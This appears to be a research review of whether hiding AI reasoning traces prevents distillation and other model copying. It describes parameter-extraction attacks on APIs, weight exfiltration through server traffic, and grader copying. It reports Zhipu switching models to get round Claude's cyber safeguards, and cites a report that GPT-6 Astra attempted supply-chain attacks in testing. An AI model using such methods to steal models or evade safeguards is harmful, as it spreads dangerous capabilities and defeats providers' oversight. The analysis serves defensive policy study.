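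When given harmful requests, students trained on real traces responded safely more often than those trained on reconstructed traces for three of the four teachers, and equally often for the fourth. With Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the teacher, 20.0% of responses were safe after training on real traces and 12.1% after training on reconstructed ones. All these students were unsafe most of the time, so the test provides little evidence about well-aligned models. Still, the results weakly suggest that reconstruction can carry over a teacher's skill while losing more of its caution.

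A student that can already reason may get worse when trained on the same kind of text. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model that scored 95.2% on MATH-500. The model wrote reasoning traces for 935 problems, once without seeing the answer and once after being told the answer. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and trained a copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1% on MATH-500, while the other copy scored 78.9%. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the gap was 27.2 points.

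The damaging traces often stated the answer near the beginning and then justified it. Students trained on them did the same on new problems, even though they hadn't been given the answers. They also failed to reach any answer more often, on 7.4% of MATH-500 problems compared with 0.4%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that reconstructed traces can teach better than real ones because they leave out dead ends. Lee and colleagues' experiment shows that a student can do worse when its training text leaves out the search. Both can be right, since a model that doesn't yet reason may benefit from clean steps, while a strong one needs practice searching for solutions. That would make reconstruction least useful to well-funded developers, who start from strong models. But most of the loss in Lee and colleagues' experiment came from how they asked for the traces. Other instructions cut it from 16.2 points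 to about one, with the answer still visible. They also found no harm on multiple-choice science questions. Because their model was its own teacher, they measured how much such traces can hurt performance, not what a stronger teacher might add.

### What changes after reinforcement learning

Those studies tested their students right after fine-tuning, but a developer who wants the best possible model would continue with reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the harm to a student from hiding traces should be measured only after that stage, because a student trained on worse text can still catch up.

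Their explanation relies on a measure called pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

> pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a test has two problems. Model A solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Model B solves the first 60% of the time and the second 10% of the time.

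| | First problem | Second problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| Model B | 60% | 10% | 35% | 98% |

Model A is better to use today, but B is the better starting point for reinforcement learning, which can only reward successes that occur. If each model tries the second problem eight times during training, A will fail every time and learn nothing. B has a 57% chance of at least one success, and each success makes it more likely to use the same approach again. A good starting point therefore needs some chance of solving many problems, even if it isn't reliable yet.

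Distillation tends to provide this because of the way its loss works. Write *t*(*x*) for the probability that the teacher produces a text *x*, and *s*(*x*) for the student's. On average, distillation reduces

> the sum over all texts *x* of *t*(*x*) × log( *t*(*x*) / *s*(*x*) )

which becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher often writes. The student has to cover all of the teacher's approaches, even those it can't yet carry out well. Reinforcement learning, at least in the common version that also rewards variety, amounts to reducing

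> the sum over all texts *x* of *s*(*x*) × log( *s*(*x*) / *c*(*x*) )

where *c* is an imaginary teacher that strongly favours correct answers. This sum grows when the student writes wrong answers. It contains no comparable penalty for ignoring some of the right ones, so the student can concentrate on the approaches that already work. Javaheri and colleagues prove both statements but call the link to pass@k speculative.

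In the models tested, reinforcement learning raised pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt, more than distillation did. When *k* was large, distillation did more to raise pass@k, the share solved at least once in *k* attempts. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the highest accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B, the main student in these experiments, averaged 2.2% on three mathematics tests before either kind of training. It reached 19.8% after distillation from an open-weight 14B teacher, 24.3% after reinforcement learning alone, and 30.5% after both.

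DeepSeek found that distillation beat reinforcement learning by a wide margin, but *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a related workshop paper, notes that studies comparing the two conflict. Differences between the teachers may explain much of the conflict. DeepSeek's students learned from R1's long traces, while Javaheri and colleagues' 14B teacher writes ordinary worked solutions. Javaheri and colleagues also limited test responses to 2,048 tokens, less than a quarter of R1's average length on contest problems, which puts students that reason at length at a disadvantage.

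### Summaries against full traces

Javaheri and colleagues then compared distillation on full traces with distillation on text rebuilt from summaries. A weak 3B model rebuilt the text without any special training for the task. They first used the 14B open-weight teacher, whose full text they had. Minerva Math is a set of problems about as hard as those in MATH-500.

| Llama-3.2-3B student (scores in %) | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH-500 |
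|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on full traces | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Distillation on rebuilt traces | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Rebuilt traces, then reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| Full traces, second round of both | 48.4 | 26.1 | 22.4 |
| Rebuilt traces, second round of both | 49.0 | 23.5 | 20.6 |

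Before reinforcement learning, the student taught with full traces scored higher on every test than the student taught without them. Afterwards, they scored about the same on the two harder tests, and both scored well above the student that had never had a teacher. Javaheri and colleagues base their conclusion on these two tests because, they argue, people copy a strong teacher to do well on difficult problems.

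On GSM8K, however, the student with rebuilt traces finished 12 points behind the student with full traces and did worse than reinforcement learning alone. A second round of training on harder questions removed that gap, but the student with full traces then moved ahead by 2.6 and 1.8 points on the harder tests. Differences that small could be noise on MATH-500, where one point is five problems. Still, the second round doesn't support the idea that the gap keeps closing with more training.

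The useful information came from the summaries. When the 3B helper wrote solutions without them, its text gave the student no advantage after reinforcement learning. Students trained directly on the summaries, without expansion, improved at first but ended up no better than if they had skipped distillation. This last result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' findings.

The researchers repeated the experiment with three commercial teachers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the first two, they used a known weakness to recover the full hidden traces and compare them with the rebuilt ones. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the full traces averaged 29.1% with Claude as teacher and 28.8% with GPT-5 mini. Students trained on rebuilt traces reached similar scores on the two harder tests. On GSM8K, they scored higher than the full-trace student when Claude was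 the teacher and lower when GPT-5 mini was. Gemini's rebuilt traces also worked, but Google had already fixed the weakness, so there were no full traces to compare them with.

### How far the result reaches

Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough to rebuild approximate traces. They tested this only on mathematics, with student models of up to 3B parameters and without any provider's most capable model as a teacher. They give limited computing power as one reason for using small students and safety as one reason for leaving out the most capable teachers.

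The hidden traces in the experiment were also very short, with a median of 175 tokens, or roughly 130 words, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the setting used for the main comparison. Even GPT-5.4 mini's summaries in Zhang and colleagues' study were longer, with a median of 592 tokens. A summary can preserve almost everything in a 130-word trace, but not in a trace of tens of thousands of tokens, where concealment should withhold the most. When the researchers had Claude reason at maximum effort, the median rose to 430 tokens and the full traces produced slightly better students. R1's traces in Zhang and colleagues' experiment averaged 6,131 tokens. The weak helper achieved only about half the gain from real traces in the two places where real traces helped most, although this was without reinforcement learning afterwards.

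The student was probably too weak to benefit from a strong teacher. It averaged 30.5% when trained on the open-weight 14B model's worked solutions and slightly less when trained on full traces from Claude and GPT-5 mini. If a much better teacher's hidden reasoning adds nothing for this student, the experiment can't show how much a summary loses. Other students were even less informative. Qwen2.5 models ended with the same scores whether the researchers distilled on full traces, on rebuilt ones or not at all. Two other small models performed too poorly to test. Reinforcement learning without a teacher raised the untuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to 59.0% on MATH-500, while the same model reached at most 33.2% in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

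The argument behind the result is stronger than the experiment. A useful answer to a hard question has to include its reasoning. Someone who asks for a proof needs every step, and a student can learn from those same steps. A provider that removes them makes its product worse for everyone, and customers can move to a competitor that keeps them. This argument applies best to proofs and worked solutions, and less well to tasks where the finished product reveals little about how the model found it. A working program, for example, may not show which approaches failed first. Javaheri and colleagues expect rebuilding the reasoning to work there too, because a model that uses tools over many steps produces visible text along the way.

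Tests by the companies give reason to doubt this. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on Anthropic's document of the same name, Anthropic found that students gained clearly less on multi-step coding and cyber tests when it summarised both the reasoning and the text between tool calls, but results for biology were mixed. Javaheri and colleagues object that Anthropic tested the students without giving them reinforcement learning after distillation, and they raise the same objection to defences that poison visible traces. However, OpenAI has reported a result on security tasks that contradicts theirs.

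## Which ways of copying a model need no reasoning traces?

A provider that hides its model's reasoning traces must still return useful output and store the weights on a computer, and outsiders can exploit both. They can query the model to recover its behaviour or parameters, or take the weights outright. Researchers were studying these forms of model stealing years before reasoning models existed, and much of it never relied on traces. If one of these routes works nearly as well as training on traces, hiding the traces does little to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

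### Solving for the parameters

Some models are simple enough to work out exactly from their outputs. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated this with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions. The model multiplies each of its *d* inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability *p*. Reversing the conversion gives

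> log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *b*

Anyone who sees the probability can compute the left side, so each query produces one linear equation. There are *d* + 1 unknowns, and *d* + 1 independent queries are enough to find them all. Take an invented model that scores loan applications on two inputs:

| Inputs sent | Probability returned | log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) | What it reveals |
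|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.269 | −1.0 | *b* = −1.0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.731 | 1.0 | *w*₁ = 2.0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.378 | −0.5 | *w*₂ = 0.5 |

A simple model has been copied in full with only three queries. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, copying such models took 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. They also copied a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, and after 11,125 queries the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. When a service returned only the predicted label, without probabilities, copying could take up to 100 times as many queries.

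At five queries per parameter, copying a 70B language model would take 350 billion queries, and the method doesn't work on language models anyway. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists the obstacles. Language models accept tokens, so an outsider can't make a tiny change to an input and watch how the output changes. They also contain components that the exact methods can't handle, and they return numbers with limited precision.

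Carlini and colleagues recovered only the last layer, which multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix *W* to give every token in the vocabulary a score. Since *h* is much smaller than the vocabulary, the score lists for different prompts can vary in only *h* independent directions. Counting these directions gives *h*, the model's width, and the directions determine *W* up to an unknown transformation. For two of OpenAI's older models, ada and babbage, recovering *W* cost $4 and $12 in queries. For versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers measured only the width and estimated that recovering *W* would cost between $2,000 and $8,000. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096.

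The last layer is a small part of a language model. In LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, it holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to earlier layers. OpenAI and Google then restricted the API features the attack used.

Some services still return probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 164 of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models, did so. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives a procedure for recovering the output layer's parameters, including those of a normalisation step, from full lists of probabilities. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated a model's width, depth and parameter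 count using only response times and the probability of each token the model produced. On 32 open models, their width estimates were off by 23% on average. Their depth and parameter count estimates were off by about 53% for models with 3B or more parameters. The attack needed over 200 billion tokens.

Theorists have shown how to recover deeper parts of a network, but only with access that an ordinary API doesn't allow. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, proved that queries can recover a single attention head, the component that decides which earlier tokens to draw on. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, extended this to a layer with *H* heads and width *d*, using 4*Hd*² − 2*H* + 1 queries. With 32 heads and a width of 4,096, that is about 2.1 billion queries for one layer, each returning an exact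 number. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, used 8,193 queries to recover most of the hidden weight directions in one block of a small image model, but they could feed numbers straight into that block and read its output.

Hiding reasoning traces doesn't affect this route, which depends on numerical output. At present, it doesn't produce a working copy of a language model.

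### Imitating ordinary answers

People were training student models on ChatGPT's answers well before reasoning models appeared, and early results looked impressive. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5B to 13B parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversation. Users had already posted the conversations online, so the researchers didn't need API access. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

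The students improved little or not at all on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, but they learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list only slightly more often than that. Crowd workers without expertise often missed errors in confident, well-organised text.

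Narrow imitation worked much better. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training text | 7B student | 13B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |

The targeted answers closed more than half of the gap for the 13B student, while the broad conversations made both students worse. Someone who wants one skill doesn't need broad imitation, so this result is less reassuring than the paper's title. Gudibande and colleagues also found that students became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's text, so imitation can pass on some of a teacher's caution along with its style.

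Later work changes this finding less than its headline scores suggest. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a 14B student trained with a method called GAD came close to GPT-5-Chat in ratings by GPT-4o. GAD trains a second model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, and trains the student to make its answers harder to distinguish. This rewards the student for resembling the teacher, and general ratings of chat quality may reward the same thing. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GAD to train a 4B student on mathematics, with GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher. The student's AIME 2024 score rose only from 24.2% to 27.5%.

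*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also found that a student can write less like its teacher without being less accurate. It compared six copying methods, using a 70B teacher, an 8B student and 1,000 queries. Plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers gave an average accuracy of 61.1%. A method that kept only the parsed answer text gave 61.05%, though its student's writing resembled the teacher's far less. GAD had the lowest accuracy, at 55.8%. Increasing the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 didn't reliably improve accuracy. Two of the four methods tested became less accurate, and plain fine-tuning stayed about the same.

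Since 2023, open models have become stronger students, and teachers' answers now often contain careful worked solutions. The tests of answer-only training showed that a weak student can learn from these solutions, while a student that already writes out its working can get worse. Hiding traces doesn't prevent training on answers, but for strong students this is a poor substitute for training on traces unless someone first reconstructs the missing reasoning.

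### Using the teacher as a grader

Gudibande and colleagues noted that a copier could also train the student by reinforcement learning, using the teacher's marks for the student's attempts at each problem as the reward. The student writes its own reasoning, so the copier doesn't need the teacher's.

Hong and colleagues built a detailed version. For each problem, the teacher wrote four solutions, compared them with eight attempts by the student, and drew up between four and twelve weighted criteria that addressed the student's shortcomings. It then checked each attempt against each criterion. The reward was

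> reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

In one example, a partly correct attempt earned 17 of 22 points and a fabricated one earned 5. With a single overall mark for each attempt, the scores were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.55.

This raised a Qwen3-4B student from 24.2% to 65.0% on AIME 2024 with GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher. Simple overall marks did nearly as well, at 62.5%. The researchers also tried an open-weight 30B teacher, which let them compare grading with other kinds of training. On four mathematics contests, the untrained student averaged 15.6% and the teacher 56.5%. Fine-tuning on the teacher's responses raised the student's average to 17.3%, training on the teacher's token probabilities raised it to 32.8%, and grading raised it to 45.9%.

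It is less clear how much of the ability came from the teacher. A program can check the answer to a contest problem, and DeepSeek's experiments showed that reinforcement learning without a teacher can greatly improve a model's mathematics. Qwen3-4B also has a separate reasoning mode, which was off in these tests, so training may partly have drawn out abilities the model already had. The small gain in science is consistent with this: after training on science questions, the student's score on GPQA Diamond rose by less than one point.

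A strong grader should help most when no program can check the work, as with a research plan or a long analysis. It can also explain what the student got wrong. In *EvoOPD* (2026), the teacher model reads the student's answers and writes diagnoses and corrections. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a grader asked to explain its method will describe how it finds errors and weighs different factors, and a student can learn from that reasoning.

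Grading takes many queries, which the provider may notice. One pass through Hong and colleagues' 17,000 mathematics problems involves grading 136,000 attempts. A copier could send fewer queries by first training a local copy of the grader, then using that copy as often as needed. In *JudgeStealer*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained local models to reproduce the judgements of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others. At best, the copies agreed with their targets on 87.0% of choices between two answers and 73.3% of individual scores.

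Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers against criteria for reinforcement learning. Hiding reasoning traces does little to prevent this, because a provider can hide the reasoning behind a grade but has to show the grade itself for honest customers to use it.

### Learning from an agent's actions

An agent is a model that uses tools, for example to run commands, edit files and read the results. Suppose a customer asks one to fix a program that rejects valid dates. The agent runs the tests and sees that 29 February fails, so it changes the leap-year rule and runs them again. The second run shows that the program now wrongly accepts 29 February 1900, and the agent corrects the rule for century years.

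Even without a trace, the customer's record includes a mistake, the evidence that exposed it and the correction, which are much the same things that made the trace about 1071 and 462 useful. The provider can't easily withhold them. If the tools run on the customer's computer, each command must arrive in readable form, and that computer produces the test results. The copier can also use those results to identify successful runs without checking the work by hand.

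Write *x* for the task, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on for the agent's actions, and *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on for the results that come back. A student trained on the record minimises

> loss on actions = −log *p*(*a*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*a*₂ | *x*, *a*₁, *o*₁) − log *p*(*a*₃ | *x*, *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂) − …

Like a reasoning trace, an agent's record divides the task into smaller steps, and the student sees the result of each step before the next one. The hidden reasoning only has to connect one action to the next. Longer tasks have more visible steps, so their records reveal more of the method.

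Some of the gaps in an agent's record are still large. If an agent weighs five possible fixes in its hidden trace and tries only the best, the record shows neither the alternatives nor the reasons for rejecting them. More capable agents may also make fewer visible mistakes, which would make their records less instructive. In the web-task experiment described earlier, students trained only on the teacher's actions completed about a third of the tasks, but students also trained on its reasoning did better.

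Agents also write short comments between actions, such as "The century rule is wrong, so I'll fix that next", and a provider can shorten or remove these. In its August tests, Anthropic summarised these comments as well as the traces, and students did clearly worse on multi-step coding and cyber tasks. So concealment hinders this route somewhat, and more if it covers the comments too. A provider could also hide the actions by running the whole job on its own servers, but customers would then find it harder to supervise the agent.

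Copiers want agentic abilities. Anthropic says the campaigns it detected targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, and the Frontier Model Forum describes attempts to transfer "full-task solving behavior". Neither account measures how much the resulting student models learned.

### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals the weights has the teacher itself, while every other route produces a student that resembles the teacher to some degree. The thief can run the model and read its full traces, then train smaller models on those traces or on the complete token probabilities. Retraining can remove the model's refusals, and the provider's account bans and monitoring no longer apply. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that a competitor could reuse, fine-tune or sell access to stolen weights at negligible marginal cost.

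The difficulty in stealing a model's weights lies in getting them out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who controls the server that runs the model and tries to smuggle the weights out through its normal traffic. The defender has an advantage because the weights are very large and what the server should send is predictable. But a popular model handles an enormous number of requests, and the attacker can hide the theft among them.

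The larger a model is, the longer its weights take to steal when data transfer is limited. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a provider's limits let an attacker remove one gigabyte a day unnoticed, the theft takes about 1,000 days, by which time the model is probably obsolete. Compressing the weights tenfold first would cut that to 100 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this danger and suggests limits on data transfer inside the provider's network, along with hardware protections. Such limits don't prevent every kind of theft, and the analysis of smuggling through server traffic excludes uploads from a developer's laptop and the physical theft of a machine.

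The thief also needs the hardware to run a very large model, which favours states and large companies over small criminal groups. Hiding reasoning traces does not prevent theft, and could make it slightly more attractive by closing off a cheaper source of the same skills.

The table compares these routes with distillation from visible traces.

| Route | What the copier needs | What it yields | Effect of hiding traces |
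|---|---|---|---|
| Trace distillation | Readable traces and a reasonably capable student | A method for long problems, plus some knowledge if there are enough examples | Removes the direct supply, leaving leaks and reconstruction |
| Parameter recovery | Token probabilities or other numerical output | The last layer at most, or a rough estimate of the model's size | None |
| Imitation of chat answers | Ordinary answers | The teacher's style, and narrow skills if the questions are well targeted | None, since the answers stay visible |
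| Teacher as grader | Many queries during training, or a copied grader | Large gains in mathematics, very little in science so far | Hides the reasoning behind a mark but not the mark |
| Agent actions | Records of long tasks done with tools | Much of the working method, with gaps where the agent planned silently | Partial, and stronger if the provider also hides comments between actions |
| Weight theft | A break-in or an insider, and hardware to run the model | The whole model, including its ability to write traces | None |

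## Do dangerous capabilities pass from teacher to student?

Most public distillation experiments test mathematics, where a program can check the answers and the skill being taught is harmless. Hiding reasoning traces can help prevent cyberattacks or weapons development only if students learn those particular skills from a teacher, and learn less of them when the provider hides the traces. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested this for cyber skills and found that hiding the traces reduces what students learn. There is less evidence on biology, and it is less favourable to hiding traces. There is very little evidence on chemistry.

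### OpenAI's test on security tasks

OpenAI published its experiment on 20 November 2026. The fullest press account is *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The teacher was an "Astra-class" model, comparable to the GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had released in September. It worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of the same student model, one on the reasoning summaries that customers can see and the other on the full traces. It then gave both copies a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct results.

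OpenAI scored the students on two tests of cyber ability, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Bugcrowd, a security company that builds training tasks for AI models, compares the test to a ladder because it separates models that can only crash the program from those that can take full control. A score of 36% therefore doesn't mean that 36% of attacks succeed.

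The table gives the scores in percent. The reasoning budget is the amount of text a student may write while working, measured in tokens that OpenAI weights by type.

| Stage | Reasoning budget | Test | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | ExploitBench | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5 | 13.3 |
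| After reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | ExploitBench | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 | ExploitBench | 18.0 | 13.6 |

With the largest budget, the student with full traces led on both tests before and after reinforcement learning. That training widened its lead from 6.4 to 9.8 points on ExploitBench and narrowed it from 11.8 to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro. The scores after reinforcement learning are the better guide, because a student that scores 1.5% and then gains 29 points from a light round of training probably had much of the skill already but couldn't apply it. It may have learned to describe steps instead of carrying them out, which seems to be the effect GPT-5.4 mini's summaries had on Zhang and colleagues' students.

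Reinforcement learning affected scores more than the choice of training text did. On both tests, the student trained on summaries scored higher after reinforcement learning than the student trained on full traces had scored before it. Someone who has only summaries but can run reinforcement learning can therefore train a stronger student than someone who has full traces and stops at fine-tuning.

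The result reverses in the last row of the table, where the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench by 4.4 points with a small token budget. A student that has learned to reason at length may run out of tokens. When the budget grew about 32-fold, the student trained on full traces gained 22.4 points and the other gained 8.2, so the traces mostly taught the student how to make use of a larger budget. An attacker would want that ability and could easily afford to use it. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per million tokens, a run that used the whole larger budget would cost about 52 cents.

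Neither student came close to matching its teacher on ExploitBench. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. The test conditions may have differed, but the gap between 36% and 100% is too wide for that to matter much. Full traces raised the student's score by about a tenth of the teacher's score.

The students had trained on permitted, defensive work, but the tests measured exploitation. OpenAI therefore also concludes that a large collection of traces from harmless tasks can teach skills beyond those tasks. This is plausible, though the two kinds of work overlap, since a defender who wants to confirm that a flaw is serious has to do much of what an attacker does. The transfer still poses a problem for providers, who can hardly refuse to help protect a system.

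### What the published accounts leave out

Neither 日本時事新聞 nor O’Shei reports the student's name or size, the number of training examples, the amount of reinforcement learning, or any margin of error. The most serious omission is a score for the same student trained with reinforcement learning but no teacher. If that student would have scored 26% on ExploitBench, the summaries added nothing and hiding the traces blocked the teacher's entire contribution. If it would have scored 10%, the summaries added 16 points and hiding the traces blocked only another 10.

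Nobody can convert a ten-point gap into months of delay without knowing how fast the weaker student would catch up. Light reinforcement learning had already raised its ExploitBench score by 12.3 points, leaving it 9.8 points behind the stronger student. More reinforcement learning might close that gap, but it might also help the stronger student just as much. OpenAI says it will repeat the experiment with other students and training procedures.

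### Why mathematics gave a different answer

Javaheri and colleagues found that summaries were nearly as useful as full traces once the student had gone through reinforcement learning. This seems to contradict OpenAI's result, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Javaheri and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mathematics problems | Programming and defensive security, then tests of exploitation |
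| Student | At most 3B | Size not given |
| Use of the summaries | A weak model expanded them into traces first | The student trained on the summaries |
| Reinforcement learning | One round, or two in one experiment | A light round |
| Advantage of full traces afterwards | Little or none on the harder tests | 8 to 10 points with the largest budget |

Differences in how the summaries were used could explain much of the disagreement. In the mathematics experiments, students trained directly on unexpanded summaries did no better than students with no teacher. OpenAI's student apparently also trained on unexpanded summaries, so its result is consistent with the mathematics findings. Settling the question would require expanding the summaries of security work into traces and training a third student on them, and no such result is public.

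Expansion may work less well on security tasks. Each step of a proof follows from the ones before it, so a weak model can fill in a missing step by itself, but the steps in investigating a program depend on what the program did. If a summary reads "Tried several kinds of input and traced the crash to a length check," the helper would have to invent the other inputs the teacher tried and what it saw that ruled them out. It would do better with a record of the agent's commands and their results, which a customer often has.

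The student's size probably matters too. The 3B model in the mathematics experiments was probably too weak to benefit from a strong teacher. OpenAI's student could use half a million tokens productively, which suggests it was far more capable. Traces of long security work are presumably also far longer than those in the mathematics experiments, so summarizing them could lose more information.

The amount of reinforcement learning is harder to interpret. A well-funded developer would do much more than a light round, and that might close the gap, as a second round did on the easiest mathematics test. But the lead from a better starting point could also persist or grow. CNAS describes a cycle in which a fine-tuned model solves more problems during reinforcement learning, learns from solving harder ones, and produces better material for the next round of training.

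For cyberattacks, OpenAI's single experiment deserves more weight than the mathematics because it tested the relevant skill with a student that could benefit from the teacher's help. It gives good reason to think hiding traces hinders someone who trains on what the provider displays, but it provides no evidence about a copier who reconstructs the traces first.

### Anthropic's test on real transcripts

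Anthropic had run a similar test a few months earlier and described it in section 5.1.1 of its *Risk Report* (August 2026). According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them produces a real improvement on multi-step tests in coding, cyber-offence or biology.

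Anthropic tested two defences by fine-tuning base models (models with only their initial training on text) on transcripts of Claude in actual use. One defence replaces the reasoning trace with a summary. In the other, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, shortens and paraphrases the comments of 50 to 500 tokens that Claude writes between tool calls. With the defences in place, students improved clearly less on coding and cyber tests, but the biology results were mixed.

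Anthropic's result on cyber skills agrees with OpenAI's, and it comes from a different company, teacher and set of tasks. But it is weaker evidence, because the commentary gives no effect sizes, so "clearly less" could mean a small but reliable drop. Anthropic also didn't put its students through reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues raise this objection, though it is somewhat weaker now that OpenAI's students have kept a gap after a light round of reinforcement learning.

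The threshold of 10,000 transcripts is low compared with what copiers collect. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, attributes 3.4 million exchanges over 17 days to the Chinese developer Zhipu. At that rate, Zhipu would pass 10,000 in about 72 minutes, although it used many of the exchanges to clean and grade data it already had. When copiers can collect transcripts this quickly, a defence has to make each transcript less useful.

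### Biology and chemistry

The mixed results on biology fit what the mathematics experiments suggest about facts and methods. The s1 student, for example, gained far more in contest mathematics than in science. If a biology test depends mostly on knowledge, a summary or an answer that states the relevant fact may teach it just as well as the trace would. Alternatively, transcripts of ordinary use may contain too little biology for the test to detect a difference. The published description doesn't show which explanation is right.

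Anthropic's September report makes the stronger claim that a model distilled from a leading one can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities "even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects". Anthropic argues that general reasoning improves performance at nearly everything, including subjects the copier never asked about. It gives no scores and doesn't describe the experiment, and it has a motive to make the claim because it is campaigning against distillation. But the claim isn't far-fetched, since OpenAI saw defensive work improve scores on exploitation, and Yu and colleagues' student models improved on tests outside their training problems.

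Anthropic says that distillation can transfer biological capability, and that summarising the reasoning doesn't consistently reduce the student's improvement. If both claims are true, hiding traces does little to stop biological capabilities from spreading through distillation, which is a problem for supporters of concealment.

In the main published result on chemistry, Kaunismaa and colleagues likewise reported in January 2026 that open-weight models gained hazardous chemical ability from training on the harmless outputs of a safeguarded model. Visible answers can evidently transfer some of the capability, but it is unknown how much more a reasoning trace would add.

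### Blocking the subject instead of the trace

A provider can also withhold a whole subject. According to Anthropic, Zhipu encountered this defence when it sought cyber skills before releasing its model GLM-5.3. Zhipu's researchers had turned public collections of software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of text. They needed a strong model to solve the challenges and tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Fable's extra safeguards on cyber tasks degraded the material Zhipu was getting, and Zhipu eventually gave up.

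Zhipu's employees then switched to two other models because they judged the safeguards weaker. They used another American company's leading model to solve the challenges and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade the solutions. Opus 4.6 hides its full reasoning just as Fable does, so hidden traces can't explain why Zhipu preferred it. According to Anthropic, Zhipu moved away from Fable because of its safeguards specific to cyber work.

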